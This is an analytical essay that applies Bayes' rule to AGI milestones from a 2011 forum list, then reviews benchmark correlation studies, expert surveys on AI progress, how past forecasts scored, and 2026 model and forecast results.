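In 2011, robots could already do what magfrump's wording required. They can now do far more, with much less programming for each task, but they are not yet reliable enough to leave alone in an unfamiliar kitchen. At a success rate of 87.5% per task, a robot would complete all of ten independent tasks only about 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰).

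## How much a reached milestone should change a forecast

By December 2026 AI had reached some of magfrump's milestones and missed others. To use this record to forecast AGI, a forecaster has to compare how likely each outcome was if AGI is near with how likely it was if AGI is far away.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these two numbers with the forecaster's earlier opinion:

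new odds = old odds × P(milestone | AGI near) / P(milestone | AGI far)

The vertical bar means "given that". Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

### One milestone

Suppose a forecaster in 2011 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. The milestone is software that reliably answers questions in ordinary English. The forecaster thinks this software has a 90% chance of arriving by 2025 if AGI arrives by 2035, and a 60% chance otherwise. These probabilities are invented to show the method. A real forecaster might take the first from a survey of researchers, but nobody can measure the other two.

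- If the milestone arrives, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, and the forecast rises to 0.375/1.375, or 27%.
- If it does not, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.0625, and the forecast falls to 6%.

Missing the milestone changes the forecast more than reaching it because the forecaster already thought it likely, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. Reaching it raises the forecast from 20% to 27%, while missing it lowers the forecast to 6%. Weighted by their probabilities of 66% and 34%, the two revised forecasts average to the original 20%.

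The result depends heavily on how likely the milestone was without AGI. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance of the milestone if AGI is far | Forecast if reached | Forecast if missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 85% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

If magfrump was right that subroutine calling and practical robots already existed in 2011, neither could change anyone's forecast, because both had already been achieved whether AGI was near or far. For the other milestones, a forecaster should write down in advance how likely each would be if AGI were near and if it were far, because an achievement tends to look easier once somebody has managed it.

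### Several milestones

If five such milestones arrive and each is independent evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times. The odds become 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.9, and the forecast rises to 65.5%. The milestones are independent evidence if, whether the forecaster assumes that AGI is near or far, learning that one was reached doesn't change the chances of the others.

At the other extreme, the same breakthrough produces all five milestones, so they arrive together or not at all. After the first, the other four add no information, so the forecast stays at 27%.

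The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the five come as a package and a 50% chance that they come separately:

P(all five | near) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.75

P(all five | far) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

The likelihood ratio is about 2.2 and the forecast is 35%, much closer to 27% than to 65.5%. So even a moderate chance of a common cause removes most of the extra evidence.

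### A seed AI that cannot read

Commenting on lukeprog's post, orthonormal objected that AGI might grow from a "seed AI", a system that starts out limited but can improve itself. It could lack language at first and add it after a few rounds of improvement, so the absence of good language software would be poor evidence that AI was far off, even if a finished AGI needed language. Orthonormal added that a seed AI could threaten humanity without ever understanding a sentence, for example by designing nanotechnology.

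Magfrump would not call such a system fully general, although it "could easily destroy the world". Magfrump largely conceded the point about evidence, writing that no state of language technology would be strong evidence about AGI, but that progress would still be weak evidence and a small milestone. Orthonormal agreed.

To add the objection to the example, suppose that half of the futures in which AGI is near involve a seed AI that does not need language, and that the language milestone has the same 60% chance in those futures as when AGI is far. Its overall chance if AGI is near then drops from 90% to 75% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6). Missing the milestone now lowers the forecast to 14% instead of 6%, while reaching it raises the forecast to 24% instead of 27%. So the objection mainly reduces how much a forecast of AGI should fall when the milestone is missed, which is how orthonormal used it.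 The language milestone would be worthless as evidence only if every route to AGI ran through such a seed.

The argument works less well for learning. A seed AI can put off language only if it can learn language later, so magfrump's item about learning novel skills is much harder to skip.

Today's most plausible seeds are language models that write code. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers named evidence that would considerably change their view of AI automating AI research. Coding ability came up most often, eight times in the 22 interviews that covered the subject. One participant wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. Two others said they would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves to gain an edge in research. That possibility also weakens the evidence from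 a missing milestone, because a company may have reached the milestone without telling anyone.

### Pieces that suddenly fit together

Shmi doubted that milestones would give much warning. Video recorders, USB storage and app markets had come from seemingly unrelated pieces that suddenly combined once they crossed "some invisible threshold". Shmi guessed that AGI would arrive the same way. Magfrump agreed but replied that putting the pieces together gets easier when more of them exist.

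Shmi's point and Magfrump's reply can both be right. If the pieces usually exist for decades before anyone combines them, they are likely to exist even when AGI is far away. If that chance is 85%, a new piece raises a 20% forecast to only 21%. Magfrump's reply explains why the likelihood ratio stays above 1. Shmi's point is that the last piece might arrive shortly before AGI, so a forecaster should not assume that AGI is far away because a piece is missing.

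A recent case supports Shmi on this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026 on games without instructions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of AGI's likelihood in the spring because models lacked this ability would have had to reverse the change within months. The increase from 62.7% to 99.9% came from giving an already strong model a better memory, using a component that already existed.

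A sudden result does not require a sudden change in ability, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model each score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. GPT-4 has an estimated *C* of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 5, GPT-4 would score 12% and GPT-5 96%. A model halfway between them would score about 65%. The capability of the best models in the data rose at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year, but most of the improvement on any one benchmark can come in a short burst.

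### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected to counting early successes as steps toward a goal. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. An early success is progress only if it lies on a path that leads to the goal, and calling it a first step assumes that such a path exists. Climbing a hill, for example, doesn't show that climbing further would reach the sky. There may be a serious obstacle ahead that the early success gave no reason to notice.

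In terms of Bayes' rule, Dreyfus made two claims. The first was that the likelihood ratio is 1 when a dead-end method reaches a milestone, because such a method is no more likely to succeed if AGI is near than if it is not. The second was that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all, and if the prior probability is zero, no number of milestones can raise it.

Dreyfus had emphasized AI's early failures, including a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. A review in The New York Review of Books replied that a later program, MacHack, had beaten Dreyfus, and that old boasts and disappointments were becoming less relevant to AI's prospects. This fairly answers his argument from past failures but not his argument about paths, which chess illustrates rather well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, a method that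 contributed little to understanding language.

The best reply is to check whether the method that reached one milestone goes on to reach others with little extra work. If it does, it is probably not a dead end. Language models have done this to a degree that the hand-written rules of the 1960s never did. Obstacles may still lie ahead, so the likelihood ratio should be above 1 but not enormous.

### Built for the test, or not trained for it

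How a system passed a test therefore matters as much as whether it passed. With enough time and money, engineers can build a system to pass almost any fixed test, whether AGI is near or far. Watson, which had components built for quiz clues, is an example. A system can pass a test it was not built or trained for only if its abilities carry over to new tasks, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

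The same 20% forecast shows the difference, again with invented probabilities:

| How the system passes | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers built it for the test | 90% | 85% | 21% |
| General system with no training for the test | 60% | 15% | 50% |

The general system's pass is less likely to happen in either case, but it is much better evidence when it does.

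It is hard to tell whether a system passed a test without training for it. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that the best models still reasoned well only on subjects their knowledge covered, and that this creates new forms of benchmark contamination. Even if no test question leaks, a model may have practised on so many similar problems that little about the test is new to it.

GPT-6 Astra's result on the private ARC-AGI-3 games comes closer to an untrained pass than most. With the better memory, the model needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline, according to R&D World. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, while the makers of the test did not claim AGI. R&D World explains that they do not regard a near-perfect score as proof because the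 games, unlike ordinary life, are bounded and deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect).

The Next Web's objection about the harness matters less for a forecast of AGI, because a general system should be allowed a memory. The bigger uncertainty is how much the model had been trained on similar games, which outsiders cannot check.

### One model, several milestones

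Magfrump's items looked like separate problems in 2011, and researchers mostly worked on them separately. A single language model can now do several of them. The table pairs some items with the nearest tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and adds the official ARC-AGI-3 scores with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Item on the 2011 list | Nearest test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
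|---|---|---|---|
| Learning novel skills | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Reverse engineering | SRE-Bench: working out what compiled programs do, without the source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Bug fixing | FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| Finding and using software | OSWorld 2.0: operating a computer through its screen | 65.7% | 72.6% |

GPT-6 Astra also contributed to original mathematics. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. OpenAI lowered it to 186 with the model's help.

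All four scores rose from one model to the next, as they would if the milestones tended to be reached together. The forecaster should therefore not multiply by 1.5 for each one. But the abilities did not improve evenly. The four gains ranged from about 6 to 55 points, and the score on another test, LifeSciBench, which covers biology, rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%. GPT-6 Astra also scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% against 65.0%).

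Success at two other milestones would be more independent evidence. AlphaZero learned chess by practice without any language model, and an exact simulation of a worm still needs biological measurements. However, a worm simulation has so little to do with AGI that its likelihood ratio would probably be close to 1.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Researchers have measured how closely abilities move together by comparing many models on many benchmarks. One method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If all *K* benchmarks correlate equally with one another, at *r*, and each has the same weight, the share of variation that this first component explains is

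share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give 1/12, or 8%. Twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79 would give 81%.

Real scores look much more like the second case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks whose scores had an average correlation of 0.79. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation across 77 open models, and the first three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The figure depends on the data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability +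 Claudiness*, which covers a more varied set of newer benchmarks, the first component explains only about half.

A milestone that a forecaster can predict from earlier ones is not a new confirmation. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues worked out how scores on simple tests relate to success as an agent, and from this they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent. Someone who already knew GPT-4's scores on the simple tests would have learned little from the agent results.

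These correlations can mislead, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will rank models much as any other benchmark does. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of scores was mostly a proxy for model size.

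Two studies removed the effect of release date and still found a common factor. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a related measure, the share of the variation common to several benchmarks, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's sample is too small to determine the size of the drop, since the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Later models are more capable, so adjusting for date may also remove some of what the forecaster cares about.

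Some differences between models remain after accounting for the common factor. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI now uses to combine 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, gives each model a single number. That number predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

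Zhu tested how much such differences matter by predicting scores on benchmarks that stand in for paid work. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu switched to methods that use decision trees.

Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason in steps appeared. But the later group has only four models, far too few to establish a trend. *ADELE technical blog* notes that studies have found one, two or three factors, partly because the models studied keep changing.

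The common factor also can't show how far away AGI is. It ranks models against one another, and people would not fit neatly into the ranking, because many find visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while the reverse has often been true of models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A ten-point rise in the index therefore covers an unknown fraction of the remaining distance to AGI.

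### One ability or many separate efforts

None of these studies explains why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it raise scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers have the money to work on all of them at once.

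Psychologists have had a similar dispute since Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

The answer greatly affects the forecast. In the deep world, reaching five milestones is close to a single observation, but an impressive one, because the system can do five different things without separate work on each. If such a system has a 50% chance of appearing when AGI is near and a 10% chance when it is far, the forecast rises from 20% to 56%. In the contingent world, the five milestones are more independent, but each resembles a system that engineers built for a test. If each has a 90% chance of being reached when AGI is near and an 85% chance when it is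 far, multiplying the five likelihood ratios raises the forecast from 20% to only 25%. These probabilities are also invented, but they show why a common factor can be good evidence for AGI even though it leaves fewer separate confirmations. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the common factor is generality rather than spending.

Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent world, because Claude's strengths match what Anthropic has chosen to work on and developers are paying for large amounts of specialized training data. It suggests testing models on an unusual task they were not trained for, to see whether their scores follow general capability.

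ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test, and its results are consistent with both possibilities. At first, models that were excellent at mathematics and programming scored below 1%, so those skills seem not to have transferred, although Battleday and colleagues' text versions of the games suggest that part of the problem was the format. Later models' success could reflect better general reasoning and memory, practice on similar games, or both. If practice was the main cause, developers can keep reaching milestones as long as they can pay for the training, but each success will be weak evidence about untrained abilities.

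## How forecasts about milestones have turned out

We can use invented probabilities to illustrate how a milestone should change a forecast, but we need real forecasts to judge how well people make them. Magfrump gave no dates for the eleven items. Since then, researchers have written more precise milestones, asked thousands of experts when AI would reach them, and compared some of the answers with what happened.

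### Better milestones

Magfrump's list does not specify how good a system must be at each item, but a list by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, does include such details. One of the 32 tasks in its *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) is to defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. The champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games, while DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself. Magfrump's chess items have no such limit, so a system could pass them by practicing more than any person could.

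A list of separate tasks has another weakness, however precise it is. Engineers can write one narrow program for each task and add a simple switch that starts the right one. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, call this the "big switch statement" approach. Their roadmap, which appeared a few months after magfrump's comment, uses seven broad scenarios instead:

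- learning many video games, including unfamiliar ones, from the picture, sound and score
- learning in a preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world
- working through a primary school's reading curriculum and passing the children's tests
- understanding a story or film and retelling it in another form
- keeping up with a high-school class
- entering an unfamiliar house and making coffee, a test based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak
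- learning to do most paid jobs, a goal that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson set in 2005

The video-game scenario is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tested 14 years later. Adams and colleagues gave no dates. They also set no fixed order of abilities, because research groups might develop them in different orders. They suggested a rough scale, on which a system that did well on half of their 14 areas of ability, such as memory and planning, would be very substantial progress, and one that did well on 90% would be almost AGI. The scale works only if the last 10% is no harder than the rest, which is doubtful.

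A system can also reach a milestone for the wrong reason. In 1984 a publisher released a book by a simple program called Racter, and the book drew interest mainly because a computer had written it. Steve Newman uses this example in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He proposes that a milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy or society, measure the ability of interest instead of a convenient substitute, and leave no room for flukes.

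Real work seems to fit these criteria best, but Newman found that AI progress changes the work available for the test. If a software project has 100 open bug reports and AI can resolve 60 of them, somebody will use it to do so, and AI will then score zero when tested on the 40 that remain. Newman thought only two of his own milestones met all four criteria: excelling at the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, and doing laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam is debatable, since an exam is a substitute for research.

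Burnell and colleagues based their 2026 framework for Google DeepMind on human psychology. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues want testers to use several kinds of task for each faculty, keep the tasks private and have an outside party check the results. People would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the result would be a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The framework is not yet a working test, because benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps.

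The table shows how these proposals would change the 2011 list.

| Item on the 2011 list | Replacement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original, valuable work | A general-purpose system produces theorems, discoveries or designs that experts would value from a person | Second Thoughts |
| Parsing language queries | Answers any "easily Googleable" factual question better than an expert with internet access | AI Impacts |
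| Learning practical skills | Beats the best Go players with no more practice than they had | AI Impacts |
| Practical robots | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | Adams and colleagues |
| Learning novel skills | Learns many unfamiliar video games | Adams and colleagues |
| Automatic bug fixing | Resolves a measured share of a project's closed bug reports without help | Second Thoughts |
| Emulating a worm | No equivalent, because it is not a cognitive ability | Burnell and colleagues |
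| Not on the list | Attention, metacognition and social cognition | Burnell and colleagues |

AI Impacts' tasks are the most useful for checking forecasts, because experts gave dates for them.

### How the surveys worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, conducted in 2016. It received answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. The team ran similar surveys in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

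For each milestone, half the respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

The group's median date is the year by which the average of its members' probabilities for the milestone reaches 50%. If one person gives a milestone a 90% chance of being reached by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the group's median date is 2035, although neither person puts the chance by then at 50%.

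The surveys also asked about AI in general. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

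In 2023 the median dates for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every occupation were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two should therefore become possible at about the same time. One possible reason is that people answering the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, when they describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

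Forecasts also depend heavily on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, people who gave years put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Similarly, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent expected a 50% chance in 40 years when asked for the year, but only a 30% chance in 40 years when asked for the probability. Nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts, so the researchers average the two.

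A single date from these surveys therefore means little, but changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. The date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey conducted in 2019 and published in 2022, is consistent with this, reporting a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier. Wording cannot explain this change, because even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

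The survey closest in time to magfrump's list gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an overall median of 2040. Their definition was less demanding because a machine only had to match a typical human in most professions, not beat people at everything.

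### Forecast dates and what happened

The next table compares the median dates forecast in 2016 for tasks resembling magfrump's items with later events. It includes laundry and the Putnam competition because Newman singled out similar tests.

| Task | 2016 median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2023 | By 2025, models with tools had nearly perfect scores on short questions, but without a comparison with experts |
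| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could write many short functions in 2021 |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not show that it could beat the very best |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
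| Play a random computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 2028 | GPT-6 Astra learned small, unfamiliar games efficiently in 2026, a narrower achievement |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed: a leading robot that year folded 30–40 garments an hour |
| Match the best humans in the Putnam competition | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, above the best human score of 90 |

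The forecasts erred in both directions. Codex arrived about three years earlier than forecast and Agent57 about five, while the forecast dates for *StarCraft* and laundry folding passed without a clear success. In the largest error, the researchers expected robots to match shop workers at folding laundry 28 years before AI matched the best Putnam contestants, but AI reached the Putnam milestone first.

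Scoring these forecasts is partly a matter of judgement, because a task may be feasible even if no one has done it. In the survey, a task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar, for example, so perhaps it could have beaten the best players but did not try.

Later surveys moved most of the dates slightly earlier. In 2023 the median dates for the 32 original tasks were one year earlier on average than in 2022, with 21 earlier and 11 later. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of achieving the question-answering, coding and game tasks by 2033. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous unsolved problem.

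The Riemann hypothesis was settled three years later. Strictly, the proof does not meet the survey's definition, which required the AI to solve the problem without further human input, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude. But it is hard to believe that respondents who said 2050 expected a human and an AI to solve such a problem together by 2026.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities add up to an expected total of about nine, so overall the researchers had the pace about right.

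Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which measures the errors of individual forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

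The result looks less impressive against a harder comparison. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks could have given each one a 29% chance, which also adds up to about nine expected successes. With ten successes out of 32, that forecaster would score about 0.215, so the researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier improved the score by only about 0.025. That advantage would roughly halve if one of the tasks that had a 10% forecast and that Levermore marked as unreached had really been feasible.

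The researchers had some idea of the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. But they underestimated progress in writing text and code, and overestimated it in games and robotics. Later results in mathematics fit the same pattern, perhaps because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check.

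### Forecasts since 2025

The 2016 forecasts had no overall bias toward fast or slow progress, but more recent ones have mostly been too slow. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

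Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, was also wrong. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

The 62-point error may correspond to a timing error of less than two years. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, moving from 32% to 94% takes about 0.7 units of capability if the benchmark's steepness is 5, a value used here only as an example. At the average pace they found, 0.55 units a year, that is about 15 months of progress.

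Revenue has no maximum score, so it avoids this problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters should have expected faster progress over this period. They are weaker evidence about which forecasters are most skilled, because 18 months of fast progress favour anyone who usually predicts fast progress. The same people could do badly if progress slows.

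Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to test its methods against. They also find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates for AGI, and argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods may be less independent than they seem, because the people who use them see the same new AI models and read one another's forecasts.

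### What paid work shows

Many of the abilities in these surveys are useful at work. Two tests from 2025 and 2026 show fast progress, but also a gap between having these abilities and being able to do most computer-based jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The set of projects is fixed, so the test avoids the problem Newman described, where the work AI can do runs out as AI does it.

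In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold, but the best model still fell short of the professionals on about 59% of the projects.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results that November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who had only the index would have missed this difference.

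When the models failed at research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious problem for an agent working alone, because it has to notice that its draft is poor before it can improve it.

The result is limited because the tasks all come from Epoch AI, a single organization with high standards. The average of 82% suggests that some of the work came close, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data centre. The test shows that the best models could not yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but they may already save the staff a lot of time.

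### Two readings of the same record

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in response to the events of 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

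Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at a leading laboratory. If so, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, and forecasts based on past trends will underestimate future progress.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and become better than any human expert before 2029.

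In 2025, Erdil argued for longer timelines in writing and interviews. One reason he gave is that AI research needs experiments, which use scarce computing power, so replacing researchers with AI would not speed up everything else. Another is that tasks that are hard for people, such as advanced mathematics, can be easier for machines than things most people do without effort, so success in mathematics and programming would be a poor guide to how soon AI could do every job. The laundry and Putnam forecasts support this second argument.

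A simple formula shows why the first argument matters so much. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of research work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*)

If researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments, making the first half ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up 5% of the time, the same speedup makes the project almost seven times as fast. These shares are invented, and the real ones could change, since better AI might design experiments that need less computing power. Outsiders cannot easily measure the real shares, because most of the relevant data is inside AI companies.

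The two forecasts also predict somewhat different events. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it could do every job, especially physical ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much such differences can matter. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Across five families of definition, the claim holds only for definitions based on task performance. It fails for those based on stages of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning, and economic definitions give no clear answer without evidence that AI is replacing workers.

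However, different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while Erdil gives about a 20% chance to a similar outcome before 2029. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave only a 10% chance by 2027, but for a stricter standard, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should be possible to score all three forecasts by the start of 2029.
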